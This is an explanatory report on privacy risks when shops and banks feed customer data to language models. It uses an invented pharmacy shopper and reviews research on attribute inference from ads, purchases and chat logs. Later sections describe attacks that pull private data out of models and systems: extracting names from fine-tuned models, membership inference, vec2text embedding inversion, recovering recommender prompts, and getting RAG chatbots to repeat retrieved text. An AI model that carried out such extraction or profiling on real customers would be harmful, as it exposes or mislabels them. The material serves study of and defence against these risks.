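# Privacy risks of real-time customer analytics powered by generative models

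## How customer data reaches a language model in real time

Customer analytics is the practice of recording what customers do and using the records to decide what to show them and how to answer them. For most of its history, it relied on reports that arrived a day or a month late. Real-time analytics works while the customer is still on the page or on the phone. Companies now run part of it on large language models, which are programs that can read and write ordinary language after being trained on huge amounts of text. For each request, the company sends the model text called a prompt. If the request concerns one customer, the prompt includes that customer's data.

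*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs this processing in the European Union. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Indirect identification counts, so a browsing history stored under a number instead of a name can qualify. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

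### Ten minutes at an online pharmacy

In an invented example, Nadine Roth visits an online pharmacy that also sells groceries and cosmetics. She opens the shop at 18:40, looks at two pages of blood glucose meters and searches for "sugar free cough syrup". She puts a bottle of syrup and a pack of glucose test strips in her basket, signs in and stops at the delivery page. At 18:46 she asks in the chat window, "Is this syrup ok with metformin?" (Metformin is a common diabetes drug.) She then calls the support line to ask whether the strips could go to another address, because they are for her father. She hangs up at 18:50 without having bought anything.

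Code on the shop's pages logs each step a customer takes as an event. *SimPersona* (2026), which builds simulated shoppers from such logs, lists the usual kinds: page views, searches, basket changes and checkout actions. In *From Clicks to Intent*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the logs at their employer, the American bank Capital One. These logs also record times, cookies and device details for each session. The bank's website receives about ten million sessions a day.

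Session replay software captures more than the log does. It records a visitor's mouse movements, clicks and typing so that somebody can play the visit back. According to CNIL's *Session replay* (2026), a notice from France's data protection authority, some of these tools also record what people enter in forms. Such a tool could therefore keep Nadine's half-filled delivery form even though she never sent it. PPC Land's *France's CNIL puts session replay tools under the privacy microscope* (2026) lists Microsoft Clarity, Hotjar and Fullstory as examples of session replay tools. If the tool is hosted, the vendor and the shop both hold the recording. The CNIL has drafted guidance on how operators should obtain visitors' consent to being recorded. Few people had time to watch many recordings, but Clarity now uses a generative model to summarise several at once. Microsoft's *Grouped Session Insights*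 warns that such models sometimes misinterpret what they process.

The phone call turns into text too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells call-centre software. AWS's *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens* describes how the software transcribes calls, scores the customer's mood during the call, and alerts a manager if it worsens. The shop can choose to have names, addresses and card numbers removed from the transcript.

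All of this flows into the event stream, a continuous record of a customer's actions that software sends on as they happen. Confluent, a company that sells streaming software, lists transactions, mobile clicks, updates to customer records and call-centre logs as sources for one stream. Programs that process the stream compute running figures, which can show, for example, a sudden shift in spending. Any system that subscribes to the stream receives its own copy of the events.

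Until Nadine signs in, the shop records her clicks under an identifying number held in a cookie, a small file in her browser. Once she signs in, the shop can attach those clicks to her account. Fan and colleagues made the same join with cookies and login details. Only about 100,000 of the bank's ten million daily sessions contained activity both before and after login, so the join could not be made within most sessions. The unjoined clicks are still useful to the bank because they are its only signal about prospective customers without an account.

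The joined events go into the customer profile, a stored record of one person's events, account details and derived labels. AWS advises companies to run predictive models on the profile, add labels such as the customer's likelihood of leaving, and send those labels to the call centre for use during live contacts.

A profile can also contain embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a text or a customer's behaviour. Software uses them to find similar items. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) explain in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that words occurring in similar contexts get similar numbers. Fan and colleagues compress an entire browsing session into 64 numbers. These numbers hold information about the visitor, although a person cannot read it from them. Adding them to a model that predicts which tile a customer will tap on the bank's mobile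 home screen reduced the model's log loss, a measure of the error in its predicted probabilities, by 13.38%.

### What goes into the prompt

When Nadine sends her chat message, the shop's software looks up the relevant stored records and adds them to the prompt so that the model can use them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report commissioned by the body that unites the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a chatbot for a seller of kitchen equipment. The chatbot identifies a customer by email address or account, searches the company's customer database, and passes the results to the model with the question. RudderStack, a vendor of customer-data software, describes a simple version in which this happens once, at the start of a conversation. In the agent version, the model requests more data as it goes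 along.

The assembled text for Nadine might look like this. The lines for her clicks list seconds on the page, type of event, page title, and address, following the format Fan and colleagues used.

| Text in the prompt | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Answer the customer's question. Offer one relevant product. | Written by the shop |
| Name: Nadine Roth. Customer since 2022. Accepts email offers. | Given, apart from the date, which the shop recorded |
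| [48] [view] Blood glucose meters : /diabetes/meters | Observed |
| [12] [search] sugar free cough syrup : /search | Observed, in her own words |
| [95] [exit] Delivery : /checkout/delivery | Observed |
| Basket: cough syrup, 1; glucose test strips, 1 pack | Observed |
| Probable condition: type 2 diabetes (0.81) | Deduced |
| Risk of leaving for a competitor: high | Deduced |
| Leaflet for the cough syrup | Retrieved from the shop's documents |
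| Is this syrup ok with metformin? | Given |

Vendors recommend this mixture. Tealium's *How to connect AI models to your customer data* describes a package that combines what customers "explicitly told you" with their past behaviour and the apparent purpose of the current visit. These categories appear together as text in the prompt, and unless the shop labels them, the model has little basis for telling facts from guesses. The diabetes line is a wrong guess about Nadine. After her phone call, the shop also holds information about the health of her father, who has never visited the site.

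### The answer, the action and the copies left behind

The model may output a reply in prose or a score. With a different instruction in the same prompt, it could return the probability that Nadine will complete her order. Other software then acts on the output. In Barberá's example, a layer of business rules sits between the chatbot and the company's systems, where it can check profiles, place orders and open support tickets. In Nadine's case, the pharmacy's chatbot might tell her to ask a pharmacist, and the shop might email her a discount on test strips at 18:47.

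The shop keeps the chat and probably the prompt. If it rents the model, the provider may also hold a copy. OpenAI's *Your data* describes the defaults for businesses that call its models from their own software. OpenAI can keep prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. One common way of calling the models also stores the response for at least 30 days, and stored conversations remain until somebody deletes them. OpenAI does not train on this material unless the business opts in. Approved businesses can have zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing the request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Some features, including stored conversations, do not qualify. These pages describe what OpenAI has promised, which is weaker evidence than an audit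 of what it stores.

The provider also uses subcontractors. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, last updated in July 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras for cloud computing, and Snowflake for data warehousing. Accenture and TaskUs, which works from the Philippines, moderate content. A listed company does not necessarily receive every prompt. Moderators, for example, receive only samples that OpenAI's systems have flagged. Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, the shop gives a general authorisation instead of choosing each subcontractor, and OpenAI notifies it of changes.

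Under the GDPR, the pharmacy is a controller. The replay vendor and the model provider are processors as long as they only follow the pharmacy's instructions. Barberá doubts that this describes most rented models. A provider that keeps data for its own purposes, such as improving the model, becomes a controller for that use, and Barberá suggests that joint control may often be the better description. The abuse logs are debatable, since OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own policies.

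### What a language model adds to older analytics

Shops could already follow up on abandoned baskets without a language model. Chat messages and phone calls were much harder to use because somebody had to read or listen to them. *LLM-Based Insight Extraction for Contact Center Analytics and Cost-Efficient Deployment* (Embar, Mehlinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system built at the network company Cisco. It extracts the reason for each customer's call, which is then used to detect trends and sort later calls.

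The older method also required a separate classifier for each question, trained on examples that people had labelled. With a general-purpose model, a company supplies the specifics "at each prompt", as Confluent puts it, so customer data has to arrive at that moment instead of in an overnight batch. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) reports a test of this approach on real calls at the telephone-software company Dialpad. Each of 22 models received transcripts and other call-centre material with lists of permitted answers, but no training examples. Thirteen were ordinary language models, and nine were "decision models", which pick an answer from the list and attach a probability. The best performer, the language model Qwen-3.8-27B, averaged 78.6% across six classification tasks. It scored 55.2% when choosing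 a call's outcome from 30 labels and 88.1% on yes-or-no questions about service quality.

For privacy, the ease of adding a label matters more than those percentages. An employee only has to write a one-line description, which could be "probably pregnant" as easily as "billing question". *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used the same approach, with no training examples, to make a model guess six private attributes from a text description of the ads a person saw in one session.

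The decision models at Dialpad also tended to assign an intent to requests that matched none of the available ones. Eight of the nine models recognised only 6 to 27% of such requests, while Qwen-3.8-27B recognised 81%. A system built on one of the weaker models will therefore usually put a customer in a category even when none fits.

A language model connected to the shop's other software can also act on what it reads, by looking up old orders or changing an address. Nobody then decides in advance which of Nadine's records the model will use in a conversation.

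Customer profiles written by a language model don't always improve predictions. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compared two kinds of written profile with a simple average of past behaviour. Across all users, the written profiles were about 31% and 22% worse than the simple average at placing the right items in the top ten. They did better, by about 19% and 14%, only for users who explore beyond their habits. A company that says it needs written profiles should be able to identify the customers it needs them for.

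### What speed adds

Tealium claims in its marketing that a site must react "in milliseconds" when a shopper with a full basket is about to leave, but "real time" often means something slower. AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now provides generative AI-powered summaries within seconds* (2024) announced that call summaries would be available seconds after the customer hangs up, instead of minutes. The software can also stream these summaries to other systems.

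A language model was too slow and expensive to run on every session at Capital One, so Fan and colleagues used one to label only a sample. It used 35 intent labels, such as looking for a car loan. They then trained a small model to imitate it, with a 7% loss in labelling quality. A customer can therefore receive a label that a language model devised even if none of that customer's data was ever included in a prompt.

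Even a few seconds is too little time for a person to check the result. The bank's team had a human reviewer check a sample of the language model's labels beforehand, and the reviewer fully agreed with 97.0% of them. That checked the method, but it would not catch the mistake about Nadine. Barberá recommends human review of outputs in critical applications and filters that block personal data before it reaches the model, but notes that filters add delay. The delay gives a company selling real-time results a reason to leave the filters out.

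The customer has as little time to intervene as the reviewer. Nadine's discount email for test strips went out at 18:47, before she had told anyone who the strips were for. If she objects the next day, she will be too late to stop that email, but she can prevent further uses of the label.

### Three routes of exposure

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the privacy risks of language models into leaks of training data, weaknesses in the systems built around a model, and malicious use, which includes attackers who profile people automatically. The pharmacy case needs a slightly different division because the shop itself does the profiling, as part of its ordinary business.

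One route is deduction, in which the system works out something the customer never stated, as the pharmacy did when it inferred diabetes from a basket and a search. The guess can do harm whether it is right or wrong, even if no data leaves the shop. Another route is leakage, in which information reaches someone who should not have it, for instance when a chatbot repeats Nadine's records to another customer or an intruder copies the stored conversations. The last route is use beyond the original purpose. Nadine asked about metformin to find out whether a syrup was safe, but the shop can also use her question to set her discounts or train its next model.

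## Experiments on what models infer from customer behaviour

Attribute inference is the research term for deductions like the pharmacy's guess that Nadine Roth has diabetes. To check how often such guesses are right, researchers need the true answers as well as the records. Most of these experiments therefore rely on volunteers who donate their data and fill in a survey about themselves.

### From events to a profile

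Software first has to put the events into words. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, the events were the ads in people's Facebook feeds. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was given each ad's picture and text, and it produced a caption, tone labels, product categories, and a list of the brands and places mentioned. Human checkers compared 100 of these descriptions with the ads and judged 99 of the captions correct.

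The researchers then cut each person's history into sessions, starting a new one whenever more than 389 seconds passed between two ads. For each session, the model guessed the person's gender, age, income, education, employment and preferred political party, and summarised its reasons. Finally, the model received all of one person's summaries in date order and produced a final set of guesses. This last prompt did not include the ads, so a misreading in a summary could carry over into the final guesses.

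The model had no training examples, whereas earlier researchers needed data from people whose attributes they already knew. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, fitted statistical models to Facebook Likes. Their models distinguished gay from heterosexual men in 88% of cases, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes one team that predicted religion and political views from search queries, and another that inferred race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that general-purpose language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit posts, at a fraction of the time and cost of human analysts.

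### Guesses from Facebook ads

The ads came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers install a browser plug-in that records the ads they see. The filtered data, collected between 2021 and 2023, covered 891 people, 63,864 sessions and 435,314 ad impressions (one impression is one ad shown once). The volunteers were not typical Australians, since almost three-quarters preferred Labor or the Greens and only 3% preferred the Liberal–National coalition.

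*When Ads Become Profiles* compares Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from a single session with uniform chance, the score from picking every answer equally often. The model got gender right 59% of the time (chance 50%), age 20% (chance 14%), income 10% (chance 8%), education 43% (chance 25%), employment 48% (chance 20%) and political party 35% (chance 20%).

That is a poor baseline because people are not spread evenly across the categories. Of the 872 participants recorded as male or female, 554 were men, so always answering "male" would be right for about 64% of them. Always naming the largest group would score 21% for age, 16% for income, 42% for education, 42% for employment and 37% for party. These percentages are shares of participants, and the shares of sessions may differ because some people browse more than others. Even so, only the employment result is clearly higher than this baseline.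 The results from the model that processed all the sessions therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that short observation windows are enough for "actionable profiling".

Whole histories gave better results. The table shows the percentage of people whose attribute the model guessed correctly when the prompt included some Australian context. Two of the baselines use data from the census and an election study. One guesses at random in proportion to the Australian population, and the other always guesses the largest group. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of its participants.

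| Attribute | Model | Uniform chance | Random draws from population | Largest group in population | Largest group among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76 | 50 | 50 | 36 | 64 |
| Age (7 brackets) | 41 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 16 |
| Education (3 levels) | 44 | 33 | 27 | 22 | 42 |
| Employment (3 groups) | 62 | 33 | 47 | 57 | 57 |
| Party (5 options) | 42 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 37 |

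The population guess for party scores only 3% because that is the share of participants who preferred the Liberal–National coalition. An outsider who knew only national statistics might have to guess this way. A company with survey answers from a few hundred of its own customers could use the guess in the last column, which is much harder to beat. By that standard, the model inferred a good deal about age and gender from the ads, something about employment and party, and almost nothing about education. On income, it did no better than even the population guess, although its average error was slightly smaller (2.8 brackets instead of 3.1). Income is sometimes easier to infer. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, trained a model on Likes and status updates from 2,623 Americans and reached a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual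 income.

Accuracy also understates how well the model does compared with always answering "full-time", which is right for 57% of people but never identifies anyone who is unemployed. The F1 score corrects for this by combining two measures for each group: precision, the share of the model's picks that belong to the group, and recall, the share of the group's members that the model finds. Averaged over the three employment groups, the model's F1 score was 36%, compared with 24% for always answering "full-time".

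Shuffling the order of the ads lowered gender accuracy by about four points and barely changed accuracy for party or employment, so the ads' content mattered more than their order. Facebook's systems had chosen the ads for each person, which means the model was partly recovering Facebook's guesses about that person. A shop's event stream does not contain those guesses, but it does contain the customer's own searches and purchases.

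The researchers also asked six people to make the same guesses for 100 sessions. The annotators averaged 74% on gender, against 76% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 100 sessions, each model's score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. The gaps were wider for education (34% for the annotators, 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and employment (38% and 53%). But always guessing the largest group would score about 42% on both, better than the annotators did, so they are a weak baseline. The annotators also saw the ad images, while the models received written descriptions. The comparison shows that six people working by intuition had no advantage over these models, but not that the models match a trained profiler.

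Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions in 138 seconds for $0.179. The annotators took about two hours, which would cost $40 at $20 an hour. They therefore took about 52 times as long and would cost about 223 times as much. At the model's rate, processing all 63,864 sessions would cost about $114. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right in only 60 of the 100 sessions, a lower accuracy than GPT-5's.

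Models have improved since. *VRLLM* (2026) tested several of them, without training them on the task, by having them score 10,000 transactions from two classes. GPT-6 Astra's average scores for the two classes were 0.17 apart, compared with 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper still found that precise scores require training on the task. It did not test personal traits, so it gives only indirect evidence that the ad results would be better today.

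### What purchases reveal

Purchase records are closer to the data a shop holds. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) used 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 American customers who had also answered a survey. They recorded only which product categories each customer had bought from, then trained a simple classifier on data from 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

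The classifier's performance was measured by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen person with a trait a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached about 0.9 for gender, 0.87 for being 55 or older and 0.81 for being Black. A random 15% of the categories was enough to predict gender with an AUC above 0.8. Some purchases were strong clues on their own. Buying a container for used needles was associated with more than seven times the odds of diabetes, and buying rolling papers with more than thirty times the odds of marijuana use.

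The classifier's AUC for diabetes was only 0.61. One reason is that the survey asked whether anyone in the household had diabetes, so the shopper and the patient could be different people. When Berke and colleagues kept only customers who lived alone and did not share their account, the AUC rose to 0.82. Nadine's test strips present the same problem, because she was buying them for her father.

In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B histories from the same Amazon dataset, with no training examples. Both papers report an AUC for four traits.

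| Trait | AUC, trained classifier (Berke and colleagues) | AUC, untrained language model (Mitsuhashi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Marijuana | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Alcohol | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The comparison is rough because the teams selected different customers and treated people who had recently quit differently. Still, it gives no reason to think that a language model infers more from a shopping history than an ordinary classifier with good training data. But a language model can also attempt to infer traits for which nobody has collected labels. It did well on events that lead to distinctive purchases, with an AUC of 0.82 for having become pregnant and 0.79 for having had a child. It performed at chance for job loss and divorce.

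A major Japanese bank already uses the language-model method to profile tens of millions of customers, according to Mitsuhashi and colleagues. Sending each customer's history to a model would cost too much, so the bank sends each common type of transaction once, and the model lists likely traits of the people who make it. Software then copies those labels to every customer with a matching transaction. About 50,000 transaction types cover most of the bank's log, at roughly 1/300 of the cost of sending every history. On the Amazon data, this shortcut was as accurate on average as reading every full history, though somewhat less accurate for pregnancy.

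Bank staff used to read customers' transactions by hand, so they could identify only a handful of audiences. They did not try to detect life events from signs such as a recent payment to a maternity clinic. Staff can now search the whole customer base with a description in ordinary language.

The labels can be less reliable than they appear. The model's top label for people who paid a firm offering babysitting, housekeeping and care for the elderly was a busy parent in a two-income household, which it estimated fitted about 45% of them. If that estimate is close, the label is wrong for more than half of these customers unless the bank filters out weak labels. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested accuracy only on the Amazon data, so nobody outside the bank can tell how often its labels are right. They acknowledge that their method resembles an attack on private attributes, and they left sexual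 orientation out of the design for ethical reasons.

### What conversations, movements and recommendations reveal

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed every message in which a person stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the model Llama-3.3-70B to guess three attributes from the remaining messages. The scores below are F1 scores weighted by the size of each group.

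| Attribute | Language model | Trained classifier | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age (4 brackets) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The country score is probably high partly because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese and the filter did not target place names or local currencies. For age, the language model barely improved on the classifier. Even so, deleting people's explicit statements left much of the information that models use to infer these traits, which is why some proposed defences rewrite the whole text.

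The errors followed a pattern. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It misread about half of the Pakistani participants, often as American or British. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its written explanations and found that it treated technical questions as a sign of being male and Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and modern interests as a sign of youth.

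For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT conversations gave the best guesses about age, education and voting, while Google searches were best for income and YouTube searches for religion. All four sources scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on gender, but 174 of the 212 were men, so always answering "male" would score 0.74. A support chat is shorter than these histories and mostly concerns an order, so a chat alone would probably reveal less, but a shop can combine it with purchases and searches.

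The evidence on location is thinner. *HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned a week of visits into a written diary and had small language models infer habits from the places visited, then demographics from the habits. The better model reached 44% accuracy on age with four options, 29% on income with six and 25% on education with five. The 6,000 people were simulated, so the test measured whether a model could recover the simulation's assumptions. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on movement records, which predicted income best and the other traits only weakly.

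Recommendations can expose people much as ads can. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) inferred gender from the items a system recommended, with 65% accuracy on one music dataset and up to 68% on another dataset. As with the ads, these figures mean little without knowing the share of men and women in each dataset. In *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered age and gender in 87% of cases, but their attack extracted details already stated in the hidden prompt rather than inferring them.

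### How an accurate model mislabels most of the people it flags

AUC measures how well a model distinguishes a person who has a trait from one who does not. A company has the different task of picking a few people out of a large group.

Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 20,000 (2%) are pregnant. Its model for detecting pregnancy has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 18,000 of the pregnant customers and misses 2,000. It also has 95% specificity, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 customers who are not pregnant, or 49,000 people. Of the 67,000 customers flagged, only 18,000 (27%) are pregnant.

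The model classifies 94.9% of all customers correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be correct for about 98%. This is because few customers have the trait (a low base rate). If the same model were used in a shop where 20% of customers were pregnant, about 82% of the customers it flagged would be pregnant. A company therefore cannot use an error rate measured on one group of customers to determine how reliable its labels will be for another.

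This invented model is also better than the ones in the experiments. For a random pair of one pregnant and one non-pregnant customer, it flags only the pregnant one in 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of cases, so its AUC must be at least 0.855. The language model that read full Amazon histories reached 0.82. A model with that AUC that finds 90% of the pregnant customers can have a specificity of at most 0.82 / 0.90, or about 91%. Even at that specificity, it would wrongly flag almost 90,000 people. The shop could raise the threshold to shorten the list, but it would then miss more pregnant customers.

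### Why true and false labels do different harm

For the 18,000 customers labelled correctly, the harm is that others may learn of the pregnancy. A woman may not have told her family or employer that she is pregnant, and an offer for prenatal vitamins can reveal it to anyone who sees her screen. The shop also holds a fact about her health that she never gave it. Whether the GDPR's special rules for health data cover such inferences is a separate legal question.

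The 49,000 customers with a false label have a different problem, because the shop acts on something untrue about them. Some bought a present for a friend's baby. Others may have lost a pregnancy or be unable to conceive, and the offers could be painful for them. To correct the label, a customer may have to tell the shop more about her body than it already knew.

Better accuracy reduces only one of these harms. If specificity rose to 99%, false labels would fall from 49,000 to 9,800, but the same 18,000 women would remain exposed, and the shop could act on its list with more confidence. Letting the model decline to answer would help some mislabelled customers. The bank system allows "unknown" as an answer for each of its fixed attributes, and *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models abstain when a question contains no evidence about the person asking.

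In Zaman and Garimella's data, the model identified 89% of the men and 50% of the women correctly, so men were more often exposed and women more often misrepresented. Reporting only the average score would hide this difference. Correct and incorrect labels can both also affect what people are offered. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn that such labels could lead advertising systems to show housing or job opportunities to some groups and not to others.

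## Experiments on customer data leaking from models, data stores and agents

Nadine Roth's question about metformin may end up in the training data of the pharmacy's next model, a database of embeddings, the chatbot's memory, a cache at the model provider, and the records that an agent searches. Each of these can leak differently, and the attacks differ most in what the attacker must already have.

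### Models trained on customer records

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own examples. The pharmacy might fine-tune a model on past chats so that it sorts new ones more accurately. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example texts more probable. The model has memorised a text if it can reproduce it, and an attacker extracts that text by getting the model to output it.

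In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted a large amount of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by giving it many opening phrases and reading what it wrote next. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, but a company's fine-tuning data is smaller and often more private. Du and colleagues point out that models are also usually trained on fine-tuning data several times, which increases memorisation.

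Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested a case much like the pharmacy's. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, a task for which people's names are irrelevant, using a collection of 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Names appeared only in the models' input, not in the answers they were trained to produce. The researchers then supplied the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before a name in a record and checked whether the model continued with that name. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter. The table shows the number of correct names in the easier version, with the number of distinct names in brackets.

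| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The hospital's records are private, so the models in the middle column were guessing. Common names are easy to guess from the context and a first letter. Fine-tuning more than tripled the smallest model's correct answers, but the number of distinct names stayed at 15, so it mostly repeated the same few. The count fell in the two largest models. Without the first letter, the three fine-tuned Llama models got between one and eight names right.

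These models had still learned some of the names in the records. Counting any name from the records, even in the wrong place, fine-tuning raised Llama 3.2 3B's total from 945 to 4,803 and the number of distinct names from 558 to 1,236. How often a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it, so deleting duplicate records, a common precaution, would help less than one might expect.

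The attacker in this experiment needs the true text around each name, so only somebody with a redacted copy of the records could use the model to fill in the missing names.

Training a model on newer material may not remove old customer data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sleeping Secrets* with 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. They trained six small models on the pairs and then on unrelated encyclopedia text, after which the models reproduced fewer of the addresses. In the attack, each model generated candidate addresses, and the attacker trained it further on the ones it had rated most probable, without adding any real address from outside. This raised recovery of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

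In one comparison, this extra training raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the targets earlier. A matched model that had never seen them showed no gain, so the improvement depended on the earlier exposure. The effect weakened sharply when the pairs followed no pattern, so random customer numbers would probably be harder to recover than work email addresses, which usually contain the owner's name. The attacker must also be able to retrain the model and read its token probabilities, so the risk is greater for leaked or published models than for chatbots.

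Membership inference only aims to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker supplies the record and measures how confidently the model predicts it, since models tend to be more confident about text they were trained on. Membership can itself be sensitive. If the pharmacy trained a model only on customers with diabetes, a positive result reveals that the person has diabetes.

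Du and colleagues report that attacks meant to detect whether a text was in a model's original training data do no better than random guessing under careful conditions. Each text usually passes through training only once, among an enormous number of others. Some earlier attacks succeeded because of a flaw in the tests. The texts from outside the training data were newer, so an attack could identify them by date. The attacks work much better on fine-tuned models, which are trained repeatedly on a small dataset.

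In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked a recommender system by training a model to imitate it. They used the imitation's confidence, errors and internal values to train a classifier that separates people in the training data from people outside it. This outperformed the older approach on research datasets of music, film, book and bookmark choices.

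### Stored embeddings

A shop that uses RAG usually keeps a database of embeddings to search. Some companies treat these as a safe substitute for the text.

Morris and colleagues undermined that assumption in 2023 with vec2text, a method that uses two models. The first, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, turns a stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker then computes the guess's embedding, and the second model uses the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them to write a better guess. The attacker repeats this correction until the two embeddings stop getting closer. At its best, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

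Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five corrections. They recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related requests from embeddings produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces. The rate was 31.6% for a model from Mistral and 14.8% for an older open model. For general requests, the rates were 24.5%, 18.5% and 11.1%, respectively.

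The health requests came from a public collection of instructions to chatbots, so the result does not carry over to clinical notes. Many of them begin with stock phrases, which may have made them easier to reconstruct. But a count of exact matches leaves out reconstructions that get a word wrong and may still include the name of a drug. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often that happened.

Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which works from a small number of leaked embeddings. It learns a simple conversion from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's own, which the attacker can already turn into text. Another method, Zero2Text, needs no advance training. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps the ones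 whose embeddings best match the stolen one.

All the reconstruction attacks in that paper's overview require access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings. Anyone can buy access to OpenAI's model. Capital One's 64-number session summaries would be harder to decode, because they come from the bank's own model and represent clicks instead of sentences. In every case, the attacker first has to obtain the embeddings, for example by breaking into the database.

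### Customer histories in a recommender's prompt

A recommender built on a language model puts the customer's past choices into the prompt. Wang and colleagues' attack on hidden prompts, which yielded age and gender, also recovered nearly 65% of the films or books in them. They adapted vec2text to start from the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token instead of from an embedding. Even a recommender that answers only "yes" or "no" computes a full set of these probabilities, which can reveal a good deal about the prompt.

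An ordinary customer sees the model's answer but not its probabilities, so an attacker has to intercept the probabilities between the model and the shop's software or find a service that returns them. The attacker also needs to know roughly what real prompts contain, and to send the recommender many invented ones to train the attack model. An attack model trained on general instructions worked poorly against film and book recommenders.

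*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that infer whether a customer's history is in a model's prompt, using no model output except the recommendations. Some recommenders include a few other customers' histories in the prompt as examples of good recommendations. The attacker submits the victim's history with a normal request. If the model returns most of the items that the victim once received, the victim was probably one of the examples. In another version, the attacker replaces part of the history with unrelated items. If the recommendations barely change, this suggests that the model is still following the victim's example.

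Both versions of the attack worked on data about films, books and beauty products, and the newer models tested appeared more vulnerable than the older ones. The researchers tried to stop the attacks by telling the model to vary its recommendations and by having a second model screen them. These defences helped only in some cases.

The practical harm is limited, because the attacker must already know the victim's history and past recommendations, and learns only that the shop used them as an example. The experiment matters more as evidence that one customer's data can change the answers another customer receives.

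### Document stores and agent memory

Retrieval allows a more direct leak. Suppose the pharmacy keeps all its customers' old chats in one searchable store. When a stranger asks about metformin, the software retrieves Nadine's chat about it and adds it to the stranger's prompt. The model can then repeat text the stranger was never supposed to see. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues extracted data from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems by asking them to repeat the text surrounding the request.

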